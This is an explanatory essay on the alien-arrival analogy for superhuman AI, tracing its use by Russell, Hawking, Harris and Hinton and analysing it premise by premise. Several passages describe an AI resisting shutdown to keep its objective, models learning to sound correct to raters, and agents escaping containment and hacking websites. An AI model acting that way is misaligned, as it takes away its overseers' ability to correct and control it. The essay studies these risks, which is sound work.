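# The alien arrival analogy for preparing for superhuman AI

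## The argument and the ideas it needs

The alien arrival analogy is an argument for preparing early for AI that surpasses people. If a far more advanced civilization gave credible notice that it would reach Earth within a few decades, humanity would rightly start preparing at once. AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work may arrive just as soon, and its arrival would resemble the aliens' in the ways that make preparing sensible. So humanity should start preparing for that AI now.

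The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which aliens email humanity about their coming arrival and receive an out-of-office reply, as Henshall recounted in a profile for TIME. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has used another version. Here, the "alien case" is the imagined situation and the "AI case" is the real one. "Notice" means the message or sighting from which people learn of the arrival or, in the AI case, the evidence and forecasts. "Preparation" means work people do before the arrival to improve the outcome, including research, institutions, rules, and decisions to delay or stop.

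### Superhuman AI, and how near it was in December 2026

Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. The breadth matters because pocket calculators have beaten everyone at arithmetic for decades and nobody needs to prepare for them. Russell's October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, lists the harmlessness of calculators among the arguments against worrying about AI that "hardly merit refutation", since skill at one task gives a machine no power over anything else.

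The definition uses the words "nearly all" because a system could be worse than people at a few things and still have the advantage overall. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The definition specifically includes planning and research because they are the abilities that let one party outmaneuver a rival and build better tools.

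By December 2026 AI had reached this level in one difficult field, solving open mathematical problems. On September 8 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, found it while working with the company's internal Claude models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Within a day Lean's users had rechecked it with several independent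 programs and declared "full confidence" in the result (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026).

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs, so a system can practice on millions of problems and have its answers marked instantly. Models were weaker on work that can't be marked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked several of them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap also appears in ordinary use. Forecasters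 often use benchmarks to estimate how long a task a model can finish alone. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared one such estimate, for tasks at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, with OpenAI's records of its staff's work and found the estimate 33 times too long.

Superhuman AI in the full sense did not yet exist, but AI was already helping to build its successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Informed people disagree by more than a decade about when AI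 will become fully superhuman.

### Why control is in doubt

Aliens would arrive with their own aims, but it is less obvious why a machine that people build would be hard to control. The explanation starts with how engineers build it.

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote, so if it misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line. To make a modern AI model, engineers write a training procedure, supply it with a great many examples and a way of scoring the model's output, and let it adjust billions of numbers inside the model until the scores are good. Nobody writes the resulting behavior or can yet confidently work it out from the numbers. The engineers know how the model behaved in the situations they tested, but they have to infer how it will behave in others. That inference is weakest for situations unlike anything in training, which a system with new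 abilities is likely to encounter.

This can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may leave out something people care about. In Russell's example, social media companies had algorithms maximize clicks, and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating what users wanted. A complete and correct statement of human objectives would prevent this, but Russell holds that people are unable to write one. Second, the score may be sound, but the model may learn something else that merely coincides with it. For example, a model that human raters reward for correct answers may learn to be correct, or it may learn to sound correct to a rater. Both earn similar scores as long as the raters can spot mistakes, and they lead to different behavior only when the questions get too hard for the raters.

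Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. Most of the difficulty is in getting it to do so in situations its training did not cover.

Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent system need not work out the right goals for itself. He cites what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence hardly restricts what its final goal can be. Better driving, for example, would not make a self-driving car start refusing trips to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds the thesis implausible for advanced systems, because a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would surely understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that if the goal omits some human concern, the machine may understand perfectly well that it is damaging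 that concern and still have no reason to stop. This reply shows that capable systems with bad goals are possible, but not that training tends to produce them, which depends on the particular methods and data used.

Mistaken goals would matter less if people could always notice them and step in, as they can with ordinary software. The usual suggestion for AI is an off switch. Russell objects that a system pursuing almost any objective will fail at it if somebody turns the system off, so a system that can plan well enough to see this has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even without a survival instinct. If it plans better than its operators, it will have thought of the switch before they try to use it. Russell writes that people can no more rely on the switch than they can beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His argument applies to systems that pursue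 a fixed objective single-mindedly over long periods. He proposes that people stop building AI this way, so even on his account better design might prevent the loss of control.

Correction also gets harder because people have to be able to tell that something needs correcting. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines no one could have checked by reading, because they had trustworthy programs to check it. No such program exists for an economic policy, a drug development plan, or a proposal for making the next AI model safe. When a system more capable than any available expert produces such a plan, people must either take it on trust or do without it.

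There is already some evidence that AI agents do things their makers did not want. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that skeptics twenty years ago said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved the great problems of mathematics. He writes that these "wild prophecies have come true". The agents fell far short of superhuman AI as defined above. Their escapes are evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended behavior, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control something more capable.

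### Arguments from analogy

The step from aliens to AI is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, a known case and a new case share certain features, and the arguer concludes that the new case also has some further feature of the known case, or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) stresses that the conclusion does not follow with certainty, however similar the cases are.

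A good example from the encyclopedia is a 1932 case in which Britain's House of Lords ruled on the claim of a customer who had fallen ill because there was a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court held the manufacturer liable, reasoning that a maker owes consumers reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably harm them and they have no chance to examine the product first. Another court later extended the rule to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. But a workman hurt by a defective crane could not rely on the rule, because the workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

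The analogy held only if the new case contained the features that had produced the duty in the old one. A lift looks nothing like a bottle of ginger beer, but the analogy held because the passenger, like the drinker, depended on someone else's care and could not check it. The crane is if anything more like the lift, since it was also a heavy machine that failed and injured somebody, yet the analogy did not hold there. Counting resemblances would therefore have given the wrong result. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy partly by the relations the two cases share. The same system of relations must hold in both, whether or not the things related are alike.

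The crane case also illustrates a disanalogy, which is a difference between two cases that bears on the conclusion. A disanalogy can weaken the conclusion or cancel it, as the workman's knowledge did. It can also strengthen the conclusion. If the manufacturer had known about the snail, the case for liability would have been stronger. Many other differences don't affect the conclusion. For example, aliens would come in ships and AI runs in data centers, but this is an objection to the analogy only if the ships are part of the reason to prepare.

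In the alien arrival argument, the aliens are the known case and AI is the new one. In both cases, roughly, something more capable than humanity is coming, it may come within decades, and nobody can be sure how it will behave. The conclusion carried across is that people should prepare. Like the ruling on the ginger beer, this is a conclusion about what somebody ought to do, so no later observation will confirm it the way a laboratory test can confirm a guess about a new drug, and one has to examine the reasons for it instead.

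Arguments from analogy typically start from the more familiar or concrete case, as *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) notes; its example is explaining an electric circuit by comparing it to plumbing. The known case here is odd because nobody has any experience of alien arrivals. The reader instead brings a judgment, usually quick and firm, about what it would be right to do in that case, and the argument relies on the firmness of that judgment. A reader who does not share it, or who on reflection cannot say what it rests on, has nothing to apply to AI.

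### What the conclusion asks for

The argument concludes that humanity should prepare for superhuman AI, and this conclusion does not depend on a forecast of catastrophe. In the alien case, people know when the visitors will arrive but not what they intend. The visitors might bring cures for every disease. A government that took the notice seriously would still want to find out who was coming, decide who would speak for Earth, and plan for the meeting going badly. Someone who expects superhuman AI to be a great benefit can therefore accept the whole argument, and so can someone who expects disaster, provided that preparation could still help.

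Russell, who is among the more worried, describes the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable". The same article gives optimists a reason to prepare, from the history of nuclear power. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 did lasting damage to an industry with a great deal to offer. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the accident. People who want the benefits of a technology have an interest in preventing a failure that would turn the public against it.

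The conclusion also leaves open what the preparation should consist of. Both a large program of alignment research and a treaty to postpone superhuman AI would count, and people who agree on the analogy can disagree sharply about them.

The analogy also bears on when to start preparing. Russell imagines that astronomers in 2019 detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to begin. The right time to start depends on both the date of the impact and how long a solution takes to develop, and since no one could know the second in advance, work would begin at once. The asteroid is certain to do harm, while aliens and AI might not, so the example cannot settle how much effort to spend. The point about lead time still applies, because no one can say how many years of research alignment will take.

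## How the analogy has been worded, from 2013 to 2026

Russell seems to have first used the analogy in November 2013, in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He recalls in *Human Compatible* that the audience was mostly retired non-scientists and that he was trying out his ideas in public for the first time.

Russell listed five candidates for the "biggest event in the future of humanity": everyone dies, for instance in a pandemic or an asteroid impact; medicine ends aging; people invent faster-than-light travel; a superior alien civilization visits; or people build superintelligent AI. He picked AI because it would help people avoid the catastrophes and achieve immortality and faster-than-light travel, if those are possible. That reason does not cover the aliens, so he compared their arrival with AI's directly. He said the two would be alike in many ways, but that the arrival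 of AI was "much more likely to occur" and that people have some say over it.

Then Russell asked the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilization had sent notice that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. The word "pandemonium", he writes, "doesn't begin to describe" what would follow, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superhuman AI had been "underwhelming". He published this account six years after the talk, so later retellings may have influenced the phrasing.

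### The 2014 newspaper article

The analogy reached a mass readership in 2014, when the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned readers of The Independent against dismissing such machines as science fiction.

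In their version, the aliens' message is "We'll arrive in a few decades". They ask whether humanity would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", and answer, "Probably not – but this is more or less what is happening with AI." The reply is new. In Dulwich, Russell had described two reactions and let the audience compare them. This version expresses humanity's indifference to AI as a reply to aliens, which makes it sound ridiculous.

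The piece backs up the joke with the claim that little serious research on the risks and benefits was under way outside a few non-profit institutes. It names four, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Life Institute. It then asks readers to consider what they can do now to improve the chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks, but it proposes no law or budget.

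In 2010, Hawking warned that a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy humanity, judging by how humans have behaved (Livio, 2015, in *Intelligent Machines*). The article leaves out this warning. The visitors do not state their intentions in their message, and the article calls AI "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity".

### Harris in 2016, and Russell's email

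The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave the analogy its next large audience in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* The talk is mainly about a failure of emotion. He says people are horrified to hear that their grandchildren will probably starve, but find it rather fun to hear that machines may destroy humanity.

Harris uses the aliens to answer the reassurance that superhuman AI is probably 50 or 100 years away. He calls this a non sequitur because "we have no idea how long it will take us" to make the technology safe. Russell later used the asteroid to make the same point. Harris shows the audience a chart of 50 years in months, marked with how long the iPhone has existed and *The Simpsons* has been on television. He then credits Russell with "a nice analogy" and reads out the message: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get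 ready." If people were counting down the months until "the mothership lands", he says, they would feel "a little more urgency than we do".

Russell gave a range of thirty to fifty years. Harris uses only the upper figure, which is also the earlier of the two dates given by the skeptics he is answering. He can therefore accept their date and still argue that the wait is short.

Harris admits he has no solution beyond recommending that more people think about the problem. He suggests something like a Manhattan Project, after the American program that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with human interests. The project would not be meant to build the AI, because he thinks people will inevitably do that anyway. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarized the talk for the Future of Life Institute that October, soon after its release. The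 summary includes Harris's comparison of humans to ants but leaves out the aliens.

Russell's best-known version is the email exchange printed in *Human Compatible* in 2019. He made it earlier, for a talk some time after the one in Dulwich, but does not give the date. "Superior Alien Civilization", with an address at the star Sirius, writes to humanity at the United Nations. The email has the subject line "Contact" and reads "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years". The automatic reply begins, "Humanity is currently out of the office." In the caption, Russell adds that this exchange would probably not follow a real first contact.

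The joke is harsher than the one in 2014, because nobody has even read the message this time, while the people who promised to leave the lights on had. The book also has a different audience. Russell wrote it for general readers, but he also hoped to get AI specialists to rethink the field's basic assumptions. In the preface he writes that "we must plan for the possibility" of machines that make far better decisions than people.

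### Hinton's aliens

Geoffrey Hinton started comparing AI to aliens in May 2023, the week he left Google. At first he used the comparison to make a different point, that people fail to react to AI that is already here because it talks like them and so does not seem strange. "It is like aliens have landed on our planet", he says in The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), and people "haven't quite realised it yet because they speak very good English". In this version, the aliens have already arrived, without notice.

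He was also describing his own change of mind. He told the magazine that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the programs that imitated them. Then PaLM, one of Google's language models, explained why a joke was funny, and he began to think that digital intelligence might be better. He expected AI to become smarter than people in "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He didn't suggest anything readers could do about it, and he saw no chance of a pause in development because China would not stop if the West did.

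By 2025 the analogy was again about aliens on their way to Earth. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, a summary of his interview with the broadcaster Andrew Keen, reports Hinton's view that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. A blog post of December 2025, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation*, gives a fuller version. It reports Hinton as saying that everyone would be terrified if such a fleet were due in ten years, that humanity is actually in this situation, and that people are building the aliens themselves.

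The post does not identify the interview, but it was probably one that Hinton gave to Bloomberg TV's *Wall Street Week*, which Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, dates to October 31, 2025. The post quotes the remark about the fleet alongside two others, about Elon Musk getting richer while other people lose their jobs and about the world needing a "Chernobyl" for AI. NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025) reports both of these from the Bloomberg interview. The exact words about the fleet are less certain than the gist, because the blogger is careless with quotations and gives the Musk remark in two different wordings, both in quotation marks.

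Russell's aliens write to say they are coming. An invasion fleet would not, so in the telescope version someone has to see it and convince everyone else. This version is closer to the AI case, where no one has sent a message.

During 2026 Hinton mostly stopped mentioning the fleet and spoke of "alien beings". The organizers of a public interview with him had already used the title *Are we creating alien beings?* in July 2025 (Digital Watch, 2025), and he gave a lecture under the same title at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on May 26, 2026 (MIT IMES, 2026). He put the idea most starkly in a Guardian interview of October 13, saying "Now we're creating alien beings" and "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark and Hinton's dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained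 that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

Constantin also reports that, on the same day, Hinton and about 400 other scientists published an open letter calling for a global organization to decide how developers must contain models capable of hacking, and to log every failure. Hinton's request in November was broader. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he says that people are putting far too little effort into "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

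Hinton has also kept working on the puzzle from 2023 of why people are not more alarmed. In the abstract of another MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he disputes the beliefs that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them, and that AI systems cannot have experiences, emotions or real desires. He thinks many people are not alarmed because they do not believe AI systems are beings at all, whereas in Russell's version humanity receives a clear message and neglects it.

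Other writers call AI "alien" without describing an arrival. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it an "alien intelligence", as the New Zealand journalist Guyon Espiner notes in a column about interviewing Hinton. The phrase describes what AI is like but includes no advance notice or arrival date, so it gives no reason to start preparing at any particular time. Hinton sometimes uses the word in this looser way too. He told the broadcaster Andrew Marr that AI was an "alien technology", in an interview reported in Heren's *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*.

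### What changed

| Speaker | Year | Time until arrival | The newcomers | What the audience should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, in Dulwich | 2013 | 30 to 50 years | "a superior alien civilization" | Compare their reaction to aliens with their reaction to AI |
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | 2014 | "a few decades" | "a superior alien civilisation" | Ask what they can do now to improve the odds |
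| Harris | 2016 | 50 years | "an alien civilization" with a mothership | Think about the problem; support a Manhattan Project for safety |
| Russell, in *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 30 to 50 years | "Superior Alien Civilization" | Plan for machines that decide better than people; rethink how to build AI |
| Hinton, in The Spectator | 2023 | None: they "have landed" | Aliens who speak very good English | Nothing specific |
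| Hinton, as paraphrased in *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* | 2025 | About 10 years | An invasion fleet that people are building | Be as alarmed as they would be by a real fleet, and learn to coexist |
| Hinton, as Constantin reports | 2026 | "a couple of years" to adapt | "alien beings" that people are creating | Adapt; the letter he signed asks for an international containment body |

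The wait has shortened by much more than the time that has passed. Taken literally, the messages would have Russell's aliens of 2013 landing between 2043 and 2063, and Harris's in 2066. Russell's 2019 email kept the wait at thirty to fifty years, so the landing moved later, to between 2049 and 2069. Hinton's fleet would arrive in about 2035. His remark of October 2026 points to about 2028, although "a couple of years to adapt" may refer to the time left for acting, not to when AI becomes fully superhuman.

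Part of the drop comes from a change of speaker, since the long waits are Russell's and Harris's and the short ones are Hinton's. But Hinton's own estimate fell too. "I used to say thirty to fifty years", he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025). Russell's talk gave the same range. Hinton now thought it could be more than twenty years "or just a few years", which is vaguer than what he had told The Spectator in 2023 but not much different. So he made his large revision before the first of his alien remarks, and the "couple of years" of 2026 is a further reduction.

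A shorter wait also changes the point of the story. Thirty to fifty years is long enough for a research program to succeed, but also long enough to tempt people to put it off, which Russell was mocking. With two years left, hardly anyone would argue that it is too early to begin, and people would instead ask whether they could still finish anything useful in time.

The visitors have also become more threatening, though less steadily. Russell describes the alien civilization only as superior. "Be warned" and "Get ready" are slightly ominous, but a friendly visitor could say either. An invasion fleet comes to conquer, so anyone who accepts that image has already assumed that the newcomers are hostile. Hinton is less sure than the image suggests. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and told Keen that the number means "nobody's got a clue what's going to happen". In the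 Bloomberg interview he said he did not know whether he would go back and stop AI if he could, because it will do so much good in health care and education. The 2026 wording, in which people have to learn to share the planet with "alien beings", is closer to his stated views and to Russell's original.

The last change is in where the aliens come from. In Russell's story, the civilization is out in space and does as it likes. He told his Dulwich audience that people have some say over AI, but he made that point separately from the story. In Hinton's version, people build the beings they ought to be afraid of, so it no longer sounds much like an alien arrival.

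This allows a kind of preparation that Russell's story lacks. Hinton proposes that developers give AI systems something like a maternal instinct toward humans. In 2023 he had called a mother and baby the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, and by 2025 he was recommending that relationship as a design. Nobody could give such an instinct to visitors already on their way from Sirius, so people could at best negotiate, hide or arm themselves.

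### Similar images that make other points

Writers on AI use many comparisons with aliens, animals and children, which are easy to confuse. In the arrival analogy, people know something is coming and have some time before it arrives. Most of the other comparisons lack this warning period because writers used them to make different points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked readers of TIME in 2023 to picture "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", that starts out inside computers. He used this image instead of a bookish mind that lives on the internet and sends malicious emails, to show how large the gap in ability could be. Harris makes the same point in his TED talk by calculating that, because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than the brain's, a machine no smarter than a team of university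 researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans take the part of the AI. They receive a strange signal from the sky and gradually discover that their world is a simulation run by beings much slower and less clever than they are. From very little data, they work out what the outside world is like, and then they escape. The reader sides with the humans and sees how little a careless captor would notice. The story is an argument that people could not safely keep a much faster mind confined, and the argument does not depend on knowing when such a mind would exist.

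Russell discusses gorillas in a later chapter of *Human Compatible*. Their ancestors also gave rise to the human line, and they now live at the mercy of humans, like the chimpanzees in his reply to Kevin Kelly. The comparison supports the arrival analogy's assumption that the more intelligent party ends up in control. But the gorillas had no warning and could not have acted on one. Harris uses ants to show that a stronger party can do harm without hatred. People step around ants on the sidewalk, but destroy them without a thought when they want to put up a building. At the Las Vegas conference, Hinton compared people who try to stay in charge of a smarter AI to three-year-olds whose playground supervisor works for them. The supervisor could easily get around the children.

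The image closest to the arrival analogy is one Hinton used in his July 2025 interview. He said people are like the owner of a "very cute tiger cub", who had "better worry a lot about what happens when it grows up". In both images the danger comes after a wait, but the cub is already in the house, and its owner can watch it grow and decide whether to keep it. A reader who finds the cub a better picture of AI than the email from Sirius probably expects people to have more chances to learn and change course with AI than they would with the aliens.

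## The argument laid out premise by premise

None of the best-known versions spells out the reasoning that leads from aliens to AI. Written out in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. If people had credible notice that a superior alien civilization would arrive within decades, they would prepare, and they would be right to.
2. Preparing would be right because the newcomers are more capable than people, nobody knows their aims, the outcome may be irreversible, and preparation takes a long time.
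3. Superhuman AI shares these features.
4. No difference between the alien case and the AI case removes the reason to prepare.
5. People are doing too little to prepare for superhuman AI.

Therefore, people should prepare for superhuman AI now, and do more than they are doing.

Premises 3 and 5 are about AI, so they need evidence about AI. Someone who thinks machines will never outdo people at planning rejects premise 3, and a story about visitors from Sirius gives them no reason to reconsider. Whether premise 5 is true can also change from year to year. It would become false if governments and AI companies did enough, but the other four premises would still show that acting had been right.

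Removing any one of the four features in premise 2 would weaken the case for preparing early. If the visitors were less capable, existing armies and diplomats could deal with them. If people knew the visitors were friendly, they would need to prepare little more than a welcome. If people could reverse a bad outcome, they could wait to see what went wrong, then fix it, as a city does when it raises its flood walls after a flood. And if preparation took only a week, it could wait until the last month.

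The list leaves out the condition that preparation must be able to improve the outcome. When the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek came out, some readers in an online discussion took the alien case literally and discussed what humanity could do. One suggested building a friendly superhuman AI to deal with the visitors, or sending probes to galaxies so distant that the aliens could never catch up. Another replied that the aliens would have much older and more powerful AI. Someone also noted that people could spend their remaining years partying, so preparing would have to be worth more than that.

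### What people would do and what they should do

Premise 1 combines a prediction that people would prepare for the aliens with a judgment that they would be right to. Either could be true without the other. People might ignore a notice they ought to act on, or spend a fortune on useless bunkers.

The conclusion is about what people should do, so the argument depends on the judgment that humanity should respond to the email from Sirius, not on the prediction that it would. Even if humanity would ignore the email, doing so would still be foolish, and would be the same mistake it makes about AI.

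Yet Russell, Hawking and Harris all worded the analogy as a prediction of how people would react. That wording suits their complaints, which were about how people behave, and the joke about the out-of-office reply works only if the audience is sure nobody would send it. The prediction also lends some support to the judgment that people should prepare. If almost everyone who imagines the email feels sure they would start preparing, they probably think preparing is right. This support is weak because people can be wrong about how they would react, and crowds have mobilized for bad reasons before.

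### Inconsistency and danger

Someone may use the analogy to accuse people of inconsistency or to warn them that AI is very dangerous. The accusation needs much less evidence than the warning.

In *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, the philosopher Bruce Waller describes how such an accusation works. Two people agree about one case. The most plausible reason for their view is a principle that also covers a second case, so consistency requires them to take the same view there. In one of his examples, a vegetarian asks a friend whether it would be wrong for smarter and stronger extraterrestrials to slaughter people as delicacies. If the friend says yes, the vegetarian asks why people may do the same to animals. The friend can look for a difference between the cases or accept that smarter aliens would be entitled to eat people.

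Someone who would prepare for aliens but not for AI can answer the charge of inconsistency in three ways. They can start preparing for AI, point to a difference that matters, or decide that the aliens call for no preparation either. Because the last option is consistent, the charge alone is not enough to show that anyone is in danger.

To argue that the danger is large, a speaker needs evidence about AI, such as how training shapes a model's aims and how well tests reveal them. Aliens cannot provide this evidence, because nobody has observed any. In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1989) distinguishes "inductive" analogies, which use a real case to predict something about another case. Some campaigners, for example, argue that citizens can abolish war because citizens abolished slavery. If slavery ended for some other reason, their argument fails.

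In what Govier calls an "a priori" analogy, the arguer supports a decision and can invent the case. Her example is the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. In it, you wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson argues that you have no duty to stay, and that abortion can therefore be permissible even if a fetus is a person. Her argument doesn't depend on this ever having happened to anyone.

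Nobody has ever met an alien. This is a poor objection to the claim that people should prepare for AI, but a very good objection to any prediction that AI will behave as aliens would.

### What "invasion fleet" adds

Hinton's invasion fleet is hostile from the start, unlike the visitors in Russell's email. This makes premise 1 almost impossible to dispute, because hardly anyone would let an invasion fleet land unopposed, but it makes premise 3 much harder to defend. A speaker who uses the fleet has to show that superhuman AI will be an enemy, which most skeptics deny, while the email requires showing only that nobody knows what it will aim at.

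"Fleet" also suggests many ships under one command, while superhuman AI might consist of many systems that belong to rival companies and work against each other. "Invasion" suggests a military response. People who expect only an arrival might also study the newcomers, negotiate with them, or agree among themselves on who may deal with them. These responses have closer counterparts in AI policy than military action does.

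A speaker can argue that AI is dangerous without assuming it is hostile, as Harris's ants illustrate. "We'll arrive" leaves open whether the visitors are friendly, hostile or indifferent, so it fits what people know about superhuman AI better than the fleet does.

### Which similarities count

Judging premises 3 and 4 requires a way to tell which similarities and differences matter. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for arguments by analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and criticizes. The two cases must share observable properties, and those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the arguer infers in the new case. Also, no one can have shown that the new case lacks an essential property of the known one.

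The alien argument fails the first requirement, since nobody has observed a superior alien civilization or a fully superhuman AI. The second does not really apply, because the features in premise 2 are reasons to prepare, not causes. But Hesse was writing about science, and the encyclopedia considers the requirements too strict even there, giving a counterexample from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess by analogy that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is reasonable, although no causes are involved and boxes differ from rectangles in ways that look essential.

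The encyclopedia's objection is that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being argued for. Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, has proposed a test that takes this into account. The arguer must first state how the shared features are connected to the feature being carried over in the known case. There must then be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no "critical disanalogy" to break it.

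Premise 2 of the alien argument states the connection, and premises 3 and 4 extend it to AI. A difference between aliens and AI is therefore critical only if it undermines something in premise 2. Companies train AI on human writing, which might do this if it gives people some idea of the system's aims. People also decide whether to build AI, and it may arrive in small steps. These differences could matter too, because both might make a bad outcome easier to avoid or correct.

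Some similarities count against a conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that there could be simple life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are weaker evidence for life on Mars today than for life there in the warmer period. The newcomers' superiority may likewise count partly against preparing. It is a reason to prepare, but the closer AI gets to the overwhelming power of a civilization that can cross interstellar space, the less any preparation could achieve.

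According to textbooks, an analogy is also weaker the less one knows about the two cases. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about what else might be relevant. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, judged it less harshly because Reid had claimed so little. Mill's objection is a serious problem for using the alien analogy to forecast what AI will do. It is less of a problem for the argument for preparing, because not knowing the newcomers' aims is part of the reason to prepare.

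### Argument or illustration

Many analogies are not arguments. Waller calls these "figurative" and gives the example of a story doctors tell about interns, who hear hoofbeats and conclude that a zebra is coming. The story illustrates how beginners diagnose exotic diseases and forget the common ones. It gives no evidence that common diseases are more likely, so it would give someone who doubted this no reason to change their mind.

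At least one reader thought the 2014 article was no better, complaining in the same online discussion that it contained very little argument and would not have convinced anyone who was not already worried about AI. Another reader replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and asked what more one could expect from six paragraphs for a general audience.

The complaint is fair when applied to the joke about leaving the lights on, which gives no reason to believe premise 3. But the joke is still a compressed argument for readers who already expect superhuman AI within decades and have never thought of this as something to act on. There were probably many such readers. They can see from the joke that they would treat two similar cases very differently, and they then have to explain the difference or change their minds.

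The argument may not need aliens. Premise 2 implies a general rule that people should prepare for any more capable newcomer whose aims they do not know, if the outcome may be irreversible and preparation takes a long time. The conclusion follows from this rule and premise 3, without premise 1. Govier resists rewriting analogies in this way, partly because such rules are often more doubtful than people's judgment about the particular case. But Waller thinks the rule is part of the argument even when it is hard to state, and that people may have to state it when they cannot agree whether a difference between the cases matters.

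Few people would accept the rule if it were stated in the abstract, but the email from Sirius makes it believable. If someone objects that AI is different because people build it, one has to check whether that difference affects any of the rule's conditions, because repeating the story will not answer the objection.

### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people discussing AI should stop relying on comparisons like this one. The first of his ten examples is Russell's remark that building superhuman AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. In the comment that grew into the essay, Barnett called the alien comparison one of two especially bad ones.

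He says people use analogies to explain a new concept, to give someone a mental picture, or to supply an example from a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens. He accepts the first two uses as long as nobody mistakes them for arguments. The third can be an argument, but he considers it weak until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest a different answer.

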